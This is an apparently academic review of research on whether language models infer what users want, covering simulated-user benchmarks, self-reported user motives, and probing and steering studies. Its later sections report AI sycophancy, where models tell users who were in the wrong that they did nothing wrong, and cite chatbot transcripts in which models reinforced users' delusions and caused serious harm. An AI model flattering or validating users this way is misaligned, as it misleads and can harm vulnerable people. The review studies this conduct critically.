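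Guessing probably explains much of the medical scores. Mistral-7B succeeded in 93% of these conversations and stopped after 2.3 turns on average, with each failure counted as ten turns. Its successes must have taken about 1.7 questions on average, although each user had three preferences. Either users revealed several preferences at once, or a generic answer satisfied some of the preferences. Scoring an answer written before the first question would show how much a model can achieve by guessing.

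The judge may also have inflated the scores. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models check the judge's work and found that it followed its instructions in 74% of conversations. A model gets up to ten attempts, which gives the judge more chances to pass a bad answer. If a judge wrongly passed 10% of bad answers, and its errors were independent, it would pass at least one of ten bad answers 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

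Another problem is that the simulated user improvises. In the Mumbai example, its only assigned preference is to avoid spicy food. But it told one model that it was curious about the cuisine of Maharashtra, and told another that it wanted to try butter chicken and biryani. The judge checks only the assigned preference, so a model could ignore everything else the user said without losing credit.

A variation on the summary task helps separate inferring what a user wants from acting on it. When users could comment on a draft instead of only answering questions, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patents rose from 64% to 100%, so it could evidently write a suitable summary once the user had pointed out what was missing. In the question-answering task, though, the most common errors were ignoring a preference the user had already revealed or applying it only in part. Asking more questions would not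 fix those errors, because the model already had the information in the conversation history.

*π-Bench* (2026) tests newer models over much longer histories. Five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each work with an assistant over 20 sessions. A file-naming convention from one session, for example, may apply in a later one. The benchmark records whether the assistant met each hidden requirement unprompted, asked about it, or left the user to bring it up. The assistant met or asked about 67.0% of the requirements with GPT-5.4, 65.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, and 57.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

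Those figures count asking and acting unprompted equally, which is reasonable for measuring how much effort the assistant saves the user. But only the unprompted successes could show that a model had inferred something from earlier sessions, and some of those could be cases where its default behaviour happened to be right. An experimenter could test for this by changing the convention in the earlier session and checking whether the assistant's later behaviour changes with it.

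### Users who have not yet decided

The users in these benchmarks know what they want from the start. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that people often don't, especially in creative work, and that asking them to clarify doesn't help if they haven't yet formed an intent. Their training framework, DiscoverLLM, uses simulated users who form their intent as they see options.

Each user's intent is a tree that runs from broad wishes to specific ones. Someone who wants a poem with an animal in it might discover that they want a pet, and then that they want a cat. Kim and colleagues build the trees from existing stories, articles and drawings by listing each work's features and making them gradually more abstract. At turn t, the user has discovered a set of intents Iₜ, and the possible next discoveries R(Iₜ) are the branches directly below them. The set then grows by this rule:

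Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {i ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, i) = 1}

Here rₜ is the assistant's response, and φ(rₜ, i) equals 1 if the response asks about intent i directly or includes an example that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. Enough near misses can also bring an intent closer to discovery. The user can state only the intents already in Iₜ, so "What kind of animal?" gets a vague answer, but a draft about a dog may lead the user to realise that they want a pet.

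Kim and colleagues trained two small models with a reward for each newly discovered intent and a penalty for long responses. In creative writing, training raised Qwen3-8B's discovery score from 35.2 to 45.2, while prompting alone raised it to 39.0. The final drafts improved less, satisfying 33.7% of the specific intents that at least one model had satisfied, up from 30.4%. Prompting made Llama-3.1-8B worse in all three domains, because the model mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. That result is partly due to the simulator's rules, which stop users from answering open questions about intents they haven't discovered.

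Kim and colleagues also had 75 people each write with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78% for the original and 72% for the prompted version. With about 25 people per version, the difference between 84% and 78% is one or two people. Some participants felt that the trained model had "anticipated what I was thinking".

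For an undecided user, the correct inference changes over the conversation. Suppose the intent tree ends in a tabby cat, but the user so far knows only that they want an animal. A model that names a tabby cat matches the tree but misdescribes what the user currently wants, which is an animal they haven't settled on yet. A fair test would compare the model's inference with the user's intent at that turn and give credit for recognising that part of the intent is still open.

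A model might instead try to predict what the user will end up wanting. The user's later choice is imperfect evidence of whether the prediction was right, because the assistant helps shape that choice. If the assistant suggests a cat and the user agrees, the user may already have been leaning towards a cat, or may have been just as happy with a rabbit. The simulator avoids this ambiguity by assuming that users have all their preferences from the start and never abandon one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may construct their preferences as they go. With real users, an experimenter could record the model's prediction privately, then have someone who hasn't seen it choose which options to offer the user.

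### Users whom the instructions misdescribe

A small exploratory experiment from 2026 tested whether models pick up on cues that contradict what they have been told about the user. Each conversation began with a system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed before the user's first message) that described the user wrongly. For instance, the prompt might tell the model to talk to young children, while the user discussed pensions and investments. The simulated user was supposed to reveal the truth only through such cues and never correct the description outright.

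The models' behaviour fell into four patterns:

- The model showed no sign of noticing the mismatch and did not adapt.
- The model's reasoning trace noted a cue, such as a complex message from a supposed beginner in English, but still treated the description as true.
- The model recognised that the description was wrong but followed it anyway, for example by explaining an adult's finances in terms meant for a child.
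- The model recognised the mismatch and adapted its replies, mostly when the description concerned the user's expertise.

The third pattern shows why replies alone can mislead. Pension advice written for a child looks like a failure to infer who the user is, but the model may have inferred it correctly and put its instructions first. The evidence for this comes from reasoning traces, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply. Adaptation is also ambiguous, because users whose expertise was misdescribed often asked for simpler or more advanced material, and the model could do as they asked without inferring anything about them.

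The experiment is too small to show how common each pattern is. It had 16 scenarios, and Llama 3.3 70B completed all of them. In the run with stronger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only seven before the token budget ran out. The evidence for the last three patterns comes from those traces.

The experiment also relied on one model to play the user, called the auditor, and on a model judge. Both handled implicit cues poorly. The scenarios often contained explicit requests for adaptation, and the judge gave high scores to models that only complied with them. Any benchmark that needs a language model to hint at something without saying it could have the same problem.

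### How closely simulated users resemble people

Two studies replaced simulated users with people in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks. They first ran each task five times with a simulated user, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With American participants, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

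The averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them. Seshadri and colleagues measure the typical gap as

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For American participants, E was 15.1 percentage points.

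Some of this gap may come from how they chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks probably looked harder than they were. That doesn't easily explain the shortfall on the 60% tasks, although there were only three of them.

Simulated users also asked questions in 18.8% of their turns and used polite phrases in 39.2%, about twice as often as people did. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent, compared with 24.5% of those with people. Users caused most of the failures with people, for example by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it.

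Simulated users also represent some people better than others. The gap E was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all the retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised an unchanged agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

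*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. One likely reason is that simulated users gave more information at the start. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one might just say they need help with a return. This seriously biases a test of inference, because the model doesn't have to infer what the user has already said.

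Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling the simulator to behave more like a person. The prompt made GPT-5-mini more realistic in some respects, but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Some unrealistic behaviour is also built into the benchmark. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it can't lose interest or decide against a purchase.

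InfoQuest's simulator has the opposite bias. Its instructions describe the conversation as a guessing game and tell it to reveal as little as possible. It gives at most one piece of information per message, and if the assistant asks several questions, it answers only the first. Many real users would answer three short questions at once, so a model that suits them could do badly on this benchmark.

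Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking of the models holds. Even that check is limited, because the people in both studies were playing customers. They wrote more like real users than the simulators did, but the researchers had given them their goals.

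## Real users who recorded why they sent each message

To test whether a model can infer motives that no experimenter assigned, researchers have to ask users why they wrote what they did. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) put this question to 1,058 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each participant chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes to work on each with one of 20 models, without knowing which one. They could click a button under each of their messages to note why they sent it, and a button under each reply to note their reaction. The model never saw these notes. Participants wrote 10,174 notes over 2,155 conversations, which had a median length of eight turns.

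The notes vary in how much they reveal. In Jin and colleagues' examples, one participant explained that they were preparing for a medical licensing exam, while another wrote only "to develop previous message". A third changed the subject, apparently to check whether the model was doing a real search, but in the transcript the message would probably look like an ordinary change of topic.

### How closely models matched the notes

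Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each conversation up to and including a given message, and asked them to state the user's reason for sending it in one sentence, from the user's point of view. In a second test, the models inferred the user's reaction to a reply, and also saw the user's next message if there was one. A different model then rated how closely each sentence matched the user's note, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (a full match).

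| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

The rubric defines a 3 as capturing "some but not the core" of the reason, so an average near 3 suggests that a typical prediction misses the main point. But a mixture of very good and very bad predictions could produce the same average, and Jin and colleagues report only averages. The models' scores are also hard to compare, because GPT-5.4 judged the other two models' predictions and those two judged GPT-5.4's.

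In one failure the paper reproduces, a learner asked how to start a motorcycle and what the switches do, then wrote "Is it a must for a riders licence". In their note, the learner explained that they wanted "to avoid being flagged or arrested" and to avoid accidents while learning alone. GPT-5.4 took "it" to mean the switches and predicted that the user wanted to know whether getting a licence required learning them. The prediction scored 1. The message is ambiguous, but GPT-5.4 tied it too closely to the previous turn. Most people who ask whether they need a licence want to stay out of trouble, so a guess based on typical users would have done better.

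Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 1 on a message from a student who wanted help managing their time. After some advice, the student added that people at home kept interrupting them to ask for favours. Opus predicted that the student wanted advice on handling the interruptions. In the note, the student wrote that they had felt close to a solution, remembered another huge problem and shared it "for better personalization". These accounts are compatible, since the student surely did want advice on the interruptions and the note mainly describes how they came to mention them. The judge scored a sensible statement of the student's goal as a complete miss because the student had answered a slightly different question.

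### What the scores can be compared with

Jin and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty inferring users' thoughts. How much difficulty is unclear, because the paper doesn't report how well people do at the same task or how well the models do without the earlier turns.

They also had GPT-5.4 score how well each user message conveyed the reason behind it, again from 1 to 5. The average was 3.22, higher than the 2.93 for the models' predictions. The two rubrics differ, since a message can convey a reason while also containing much else. Still, a program that merely repeated the user's latest message might score about as well as the three models did. If so, the test gives little evidence that the models gained anything from the conversation history.

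A plausible guess could do even better on reactions. GPT-5.4 classified 72.2% of reactions as plain approval, so a program that always answered "I'm happy with this reply" would usually be right about the user's overall feeling. The tested models may have lost points by being more specific, because their prompt asked where and why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. One user replied to meal suggestions by saying they had no microwave and asking for other ideas. GPT-5.4 predicted that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the user had recorded only praise for the detailed answer.

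The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of predicting users' reasons on 1,000 ThoughtTrace cases. The open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B made the predictions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged them. The average score rose to 3.65, and 60.9% of the predictions scored 4 or 5. Su and colleagues conclude that the model generally recovers the central motivation, nearly the opposite of what Jin and colleagues conclude from the same collection.

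The gap may come from the prompt Su and colleagues used, which let the model offer several reasons and explain each, giving it more chances to match the note. DeepSeek may also be a more lenient judge, even though they told it not to reward reasons that were merely plausible. The 1,000 cases may have been easier than the full set. Each of these explanations seems more likely than the open model understanding users much better than GPT-5.4 does.

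Psychologists have given people a similar task since the early 1990s, when William Ickes and colleagues developed a method in which someone watches a recording of themselves and writes down what they were thinking at particular moments. Other people then watch the recording and try to infer those thoughts. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) showed 326 American students interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East. The students' average accuracy was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is low even for this kind of study. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men earned only about 20% of the possible points for inferring their partners' thoughts.

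The models' 2.93 would be 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this doesn't mean that they outperform people, because a passing thought during an interview is probably harder to guess than the reason for a typed request, and the human judges used different rubrics. The studies do show that people normally match someone's self-report poorly, so a score well below 5 doesn't by itself show that a model has a weakness people don't share.

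Hodges and Kezer also found that students were more accurate when their inferences stayed close to stereotypes of Middle Eastern men. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected the stereotypes to be negative and wrong. The result suggests that people, too, can score better by guessing what is typical of a group.

### Information that the transcript lacks

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the notes help a model predict what the user will write next. The same three models made predictions from the conversation alone and then with the user's notes added. The notes raised the average similarity to the real next message from 21.6 to 30.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 21.3 to 35.5. The predictions were still poor even with the notes, since a score of 25 means minimal overlap and 50 means a partial match.

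In one conversation about anxiety, the assistant kept ending its replies with a question. The user privately noted "It always ask me questions", then wrote to the assistant to ask why it did this instead of giving solutions. Without the note, GPT-5.4 and Gemini both predicted that the user would answer the assistant's latest question, but with it they predicted a complaint.

The notes evidently gave the models information that they had not extracted from the conversation. Some of it may have been in the transcript already, since models can fail to use information they are given, so the improvement doesn't show how much the transcript lacked. A person reading the anxiety conversation, for example, might well have noticed that the user kept rejecting suggestions and was probably tired of the questions.

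Two features of the experiment may have enlarged the gain. Jin and colleagues kept only the examples whose notes a model judge had rated at least 4 out of 5 for quality, and the rating favoured notes that added something to the conversation. Participants could also write notes at any time, even after the ten minutes were up. Some may have recorded their reaction to a reply after sending their next message, so the note could reveal the message the model was supposed to predict. Every note has a timestamp, so anyone with the data could exclude notes written after the next message and see how much of the gain remains.

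Sometimes a transcript gives a misleading picture of what the user thought. One user asked for a three-day workout plan, and the assistant added unrequested nutrition advice, including a daily calorie target. The user then asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories a day. Gemini predicted that the user was satisfied with the workout reply, but the user had privately noted that they "didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition". The prediction was reasonable because the user's diet request followed up on the advice they had objected to.

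Users often keep such objections to themselves. Jin and colleagues searched nearly 2,000 of the conversations for dissatisfaction to use in training. They found 1,000 usable cases in the notes and only 450 in the users' follow-up messages.

The motorcycle, time-management and workout predictions all scored 1, so an average counts them equally, but only the motorcycle prediction is clearly a failure of the model. GPT-5.4 misread the motorcycle learner's message. In the time-management case, Opus described a real goal that the student's note left out, and in the workout case, Gemini drew a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence.

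One way to separate the model's errors from gaps in the transcript would be to have several people infer the user's intent from the same transcripts. The model has missed something if people match the user's note and it doesn't, but if nobody matches the note, the transcript probably doesn't contain enough information. Jin and colleagues summarise their result as "Inference is no substitute for asking." That is true of motives no reader could infer from the transcript, but their scores don't show how common those motives are.

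### Users' reports as a standard of truth

Using the notes as an answer key assumes that users know their own reasons and write them down faithfully. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people can report only the reasons they are aware of. They add that someone who expects to explain a message may form a clearer intention than they otherwise would, because clear intentions are easier to describe. They therefore treat the notes as reports of users' thoughts, which may differ from what users actually thought at the time.

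The instructions probably added to this problem. A tutorial told participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes, so anyone who had no particular reason for a message had an incentive to invent one. A reason that a user makes up afterwards may be a plausible guess, and a model that makes the same guess would score well without inferring why the user wrote the message. Participants may also have written some messages only to fill the ten minutes, and because they were paid, they had little reason to admit it.

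Even an honest note may be incomplete. About three quarters of the notes are 4 to 20 tokens long, and a user with several reasons for a message may write down only one. For instance, the student with the interruptions would probably have agreed with Opus's prediction if shown it.

After users have written their notes, researchers could show them the model's inference and ask whether it is right. Some users would accept any reasonable-sounding account, so this method would tend to overestimate accuracy. Comparing the inference with a short note tends to underestimate it, so reporting both results would at least give a range.

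### Earlier records of the same user

When a conversation doesn't make a user's motive clear, the user's past behaviour may help to identify it. *IntPro* tests this with small models that choose from a fixed list of intents and can look up the same person's earlier records, each labelled with its intent. The data consist of passages that 23 readers highlighted in articles, lines spoken by television characters, and posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. None of these are conversations with a chatbot, and scripted characters have no private motives to report, so the results are only indirect evidence about chat.

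The table gives results for the version based on Qwen3-4B. The numbers of corrected and spoiled answers can be calculated from the reported accuracies and the share of cases the model got right either with or without the records.

| Data (test cases) | Accuracy without records | Accuracy always using records | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Accuracy when the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
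| Highlighted passages (657) | 48.7% | 45.4% | 58 | 80 | 51.4% |
| Television dialogue (1,680) | 67.3% | 66.8% | 154 | 162 | 69.7% |
| Weibo posts (486) | 75.5% | 77.2% | 49 | 41 | 79.6% |

Always using the records lowered accuracy on two datasets and raised it on one, but two of these net changes were only 8 cases each. Many more individual answers changed, some becoming correct and others becoming incorrect. Some of these answers would have changed even without the records, because the model's output is partly random. Running the model twice without records would show how many.

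Four earlier lines of praise helped the model recognize that a television character was sincere in saying "You are really good". In another case, a reader wanted the definition of a term, but the model predicted an interest in the term's history because the retrieved records included a nearly identical term. The model did best when it could choose whether to look at the records, and it looked at them for 12% of the passages, 20% of the dialogue and 45% of the posts.

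Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training on these datasets, was more accurate with the records on all three. Its accuracy rose from 32% to 40% on the passages, from 41% to 46% on the dialogue and from 46% to 68% on the posts. These gains may have come mainly from the correct label attached to each record, rather than from knowledge of the individual user. The labels showed Gemini how the annotators applied the categories, which the small models had already learned in training. Labelled records from other people would teach the same thing, so comparing accuracy with a user's own records against accuracy with other people's would better measure what the model gains from knowing the user.

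A user's records mostly show their habits. A model that relies on the records guesses what this user usually wants rather than what the average user wants, and that guess will often be more accurate. But someone who has always asked for blunt criticism may want praise on the day they finish a birdhouse, and only the current conversation can show that.

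## Asking a model what it assumes about the user

Jin and colleagues asked models for a user's reason to compare the answer with the user's own note. Such questions can also help explain a model's behaviour. If a model reassures users who wanted criticism, its account of what they want might show why. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) wrote two probing questions (questions put to a model about the user or the conversation) and tested whether the answers were related to the model's replies.

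They were studying social sycophancy, which *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines as excessively preserving a user's desired self-image. For example, a model might tell someone who treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong. The hypothesis was that models do this because they overestimate how often users want reassurance.

### Two ways of asking

In response to the open-ended question, the model gives its top three descriptions of "User A", with probabilities that add up to 1, and then writes its reply. For a user who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the descriptions "Hurt and Seeking Validation" (0.5), "Confused and Seeking Explanation" (0.3) and "Angry and Seeking Empathy" (0.2).

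The models' probabilities probably mean little. Cheng and colleagues print six main examples, each from a different model. In four of them the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and in the other two they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although the messages range from the wedding to the application deadline for a degree in Hong Kong. If the models had weighed the evidence in each message, the numbers would surely vary more.

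The model answers the structured question with a score from 0 to 1 on each of nine dimensions and a short explanation. Five dimensions are kinds of support that psychologists distinguish: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and guidance, and practical help. The other four are whether the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, and knows more about the situation than the model does. For a user whose boyfriend had deleted all his photos of them, GPT-4o gave 0.85 for emotional support, 0.8 for validation and 0.1 for practical help. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so the model can report that a user wants several things at once.

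### What the models assumed

Cheng and colleagues asked models the open-ended question for 500 messages from each of six collections. Three of the collections consist of personal dilemmas, including posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" whose writers were in the wrong. In answers about these three collections, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. It appeared in 12–16% of answers on average, and in 27–28% of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about the Reddit posts.

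The answers were very different for WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The most common phrases were about creative writing, and only 2% of the answers contained the word "validation". An automatic grouping by topic put 85% of the messages under creative exploration.

The results for the personal dilemmas seem more complicated in the structured scores. The last two rows of the table come from 48 pairs of messages. Both messages in a pair describe the same situation, but one is worded to seek reassurance and the other to seek an objective assessment.

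| Messages | Wants validation | Wants objectivity | Wants information and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats (WildChat) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Personal advice questions | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Reddit posts | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Paired messages seeking reassurance | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Paired messages seeking an objective view | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The average score for wanting information and guidance was much higher than the score for wanting validation on the advice questions, and slightly higher even on the Reddit posts. When the models could score each wish separately, they attributed both to these users, whereas the phrase counts alone suggest that they mainly saw them as looking for reassurance. Part of the difference may come from counting phrases, because "seeking validation" is a stock expression, while a wish for information can be worded in many ways, such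 as "practical strategies" or "an explanation".

The paired messages show that the scores change with how the user words a request. One user asks, "Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying." The other asks for a critique of the email's clarity, tone and concision. This kind of rewording lowered the average validation score from 0.83 to 0.34. But the cue is in the latest message, so the pairs don't test whether a model uses anything the user said earlier.

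### Whether people agree with the models' ranking

To check the open-ended answers, Cheng and colleagues had models list the ten most probable descriptions of the user for each of 90 messages, 15 from each collection. Human raters saw the descriptions the model ranked first, fifth and tenth, in random order, then chose the best one and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

This test helps detect plausible guessing because all three options come from the same model and fit the topic of the message. To do well, the model has to identify which of several reasonable accounts is most likely.

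Raters chose the first-ranked picture more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. A rate of 40% is only about a tenth of the way from chance to a perfect score: (0.40 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.10. When the alternatives were the two pictures the model ranked as least likely, raters chose the first-ranked picture at least 53% of the time, and 65% of the time for GPT-4o and Gemini. The rankings are therefore somewhat informative, but they separate likely pictures from unlikely ones better than they separate likely pictures from each other.

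Raters still scored the models generously, with average accuracy ratings of 4.3 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini and Llama-70B. Each rater was scoring the picture they liked best, which the model had often ranked fifth or tenth. If a researcher had shown raters a single picture and asked whether it was accurate, most of the models would have looked good at inferring intent.

The models' structured scores agreed with human raters more on some dimensions than on others. When raters judged that one message's writer wanted emotional support and another's did not, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-70B scored the first message higher at least 90% of the time. For objectivity, the figure was between 60% and 69%, where 50% is chance. This is a weak point for the theory of sycophancy, which depends on whether models can tell who wants an objective answer.

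The raters hadn't written the messages and were guessing too, so a model's agreement with them doesn't show that it is right about what the users wanted.

### From stated assumptions to replies

A model's stated assumption about the user could have no influence on its reply, whether or not the assumption is accurate. Cheng and colleagues looked in three ways for a connection between the assumption and the reply.

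They first compared the scores with the replies that followed. The higher the score for wanting emotional support, the more emotional validation the reply contained (a correlation of 0.62). But the model wrote its scores before its reply, so it may have followed what it had just written. Asking the question also made some replies more sycophantic. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model makes the same assumption when nobody asks.

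They then trained 63 linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. The probes used the activations of Llama-70B and the smaller Llama-8B on a user's message to predict the scores a model had stated for that message. Given one message with a high score and one with a low score, the Llama-70B probes ranked them correctly more than 80% of the time on average. Many of these probes, though, predicted scores stated by GPT-4o or Gemini. Llama's activations evidently contain the information such scores depend on, but a probe that predicts another model's answers can't show that Llama itself has formed the assumption.

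The most direct evidence comes from steering, in which the researchers added a classifier's direction to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. I count 28 classifiers for emotional support, companionship, belonging and validation, and adding more of any of their directions made replies more validating. Only two of the seven classifiers for "the user is right" had this effect. Steering lowered the overall quality of replies by at most about 10% on an automatic measure. Steering directly against sycophancy reduced it by more than 50% in some cases.

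Cheng and colleagues expected models steered towards "the user wants objectivity" to be less sycophantic, but the replies became more indirect, with more hedging and vaguer suggestions. These models were also more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. The researchers think that a model steered away from objectivity may become more opinionated and therefore more direct.

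Some of the directions may instead represent a style of writing. Messages from people who want emotional support are usually emotional, so a classifier trained on them may partly detect emotional language. Adding the classifier's direction could then make a reply warmer without changing what the model assumes about the user. Similarly, the direction for objectivity might represent a detached, balanced tone, which would explain the hedging.

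Steering had a less consistent effect on what the models said about users. It moved the stated scores in the expected direction for 17 of 27 classifiers in Llama-70B and 15 of 36 in Llama-8B. If one internal assumption produced both the statement and the reply, steering should usually change both. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the stated assumptions are beliefs, and these results support their caution.

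### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models assume users want validation because the models learn from conversations between people, who often want it from each other, and don't account for users wanting something else from an AI.

They tested this by showing people the same questions in two conditions. In one, participants said what kind of support the person asking wanted. In the other, they imagined asking an AI the question and said what kind of support they would expect. For messages worded to seek reassurance, 94% chose comfort or reassurance in the first condition and 58% in the second. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The rest chose objective advice or information.

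The two conditions differed in more than the recipient. Participants judged what someone else wanted in the first condition and what they themselves would expect to get in the second. Someone might badly want comfort and still expect an AI to answer with a list of tips. In a further survey with more closely matched wording, raters described the author of either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They again attributed more interest in information and practical help to people writing to an AI, so the difference doesn't depend entirely on the original wording.

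Even in the AI condition, most participants expected comfort or reassurance in response to messages worded to seek it, but 42% did not. A single message may contain nothing that distinguishes the two groups. An earlier turn might distinguish them, for example if the user had said that they were tired of being told everything was fine.

### Conversations with more than one turn

The six main collections are mostly single messages, so most of these findings concern what a model assumes from a user's first message. The evidence from longer conversations comes from eight real transcripts and two sets of simulations.

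The transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, came from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm during conversations with chatbots that reinforced their delusions. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores on the dimensions associated with sycophancy, such as emotional support and belonging. Llama-70B's scores fell on nearly every dimension, possibly because it handles long texts badly. Nobody recorded what these users wanted at each point, so the rising scores could be accurate.

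In one set of simulations, the correct answer is known because the simulated users stated their current aim in every message, for instance by writing "I am seeking validation." They had ten-turn conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-70B. Halfway through, some users switched from wanting validation to wanting objectivity. At the end, the models' validation scores for these users were 0.39 higher than for users who had wanted objectivity all along. For users who switched the other way, the objectivity scores were 0.20 too high. The scores did not lag in this way when users began or stopped wanting emotional support.

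This is evidence that the statements depend on the history, since a model going by the stated aim alone would give both groups the same score. The influence is harmful here because the user has said plainly that the aim has changed. Intent-Eval's models made a similar mistake when they used figures that the user had already rejected. However, the simulated users wrote different messages after the switch, and some of the gap could come from a needier tone in those messages.

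The other simulations showed that repeated questions can affect later answers. A suggestible simulated user talked to the models for 20 turns, and their scores for emotional support, companionship and belonging rose steadily. The rise was steeper when the conversation history included the models' earlier statements about the user. An experimenter who asks at every turn should therefore ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

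### What the answer reports

An answer such as "this user wants reassurance" can be judged on whether it is true of the user and on whether it describes what guided the model's earlier reply. A model can correctly infer what the user wants by rereading the transcript when asked, even if it had made no assumption about the user before. In that case, its answer wouldn't explain the earlier reply.

When a model says what it assumes about the user, it may be introspecting or confabulating. Lindsey points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that conversation alone cannot distinguish the two. He therefore planted known concepts in a model's activations and checked whether the model reported them, which some models could sometimes do.

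*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) examined states that arise in models during ordinary conversation. The first version, from March, concluded that models' ratings of their own states could help track those states. The October revision, titled *Don't Ask*, used 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and reached a much more sceptical conclusion.

After each turn, Martorell copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate a state, such as "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". Martorell then compared the rating with a linear probe's readings of the same state just after the question and before it. The reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. Both figures are averages over only the combinations of model and state with a significant positive link, which numbered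 13 of 32 before the question and 19 after it. Even in these favourable cases, the ratings revealed very little about the state before the question.

Asking the question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it by about as much, so the cause seems to be the request for a rating rather than the mention of feelings. A model's rating of its own happiness was also related to its rating of the user's happiness almost as closely as to its rating of "the assistant", which suggests that all three partly reflect the mood of the conversation.

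These results apply only indirectly to statements about users, because the models rated their own states, the largest had 27 billion parameters, and none could reason before answering. Some reports do seem to draw on an earlier state. Martorell cites a study in which a model's stated confidence came from something it formed while writing its answer. It is an open question whether an assumption about the user is more like confidence or more like happiness in this respect.

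*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes a stricter standard. A model introspects only if its process is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Cheng and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison, in which the classifiers for Llama-8B predicted its own statements about users less well than they predicted those made by GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama-70B. The larger models take more computation to run, so Llama-8B doesn't strictly fail the standard, and its answers may just be noisy. But another model's statements would be a better guide to what Llama-8B's activations contain about a user. The classifiers for Llama-70B predicted its own statements slightly better than the other models'.

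The answer also depends on how the experimenter words the question. Martorell cites studies in which models' questionnaire answers changed when the options were reordered or the questions were reworded without changing their meaning. Cheng and colleagues' structured prompt includes an item on how far the user is seeking "validation/support", which could get a high score for someone who only wants help. A fixed list also misses any intent that isn't on it. For the trivia questions, 14% of GPT-4o's open-ended answers contained the phrase "testing ai", a motive that none of the nine dimensions covers.

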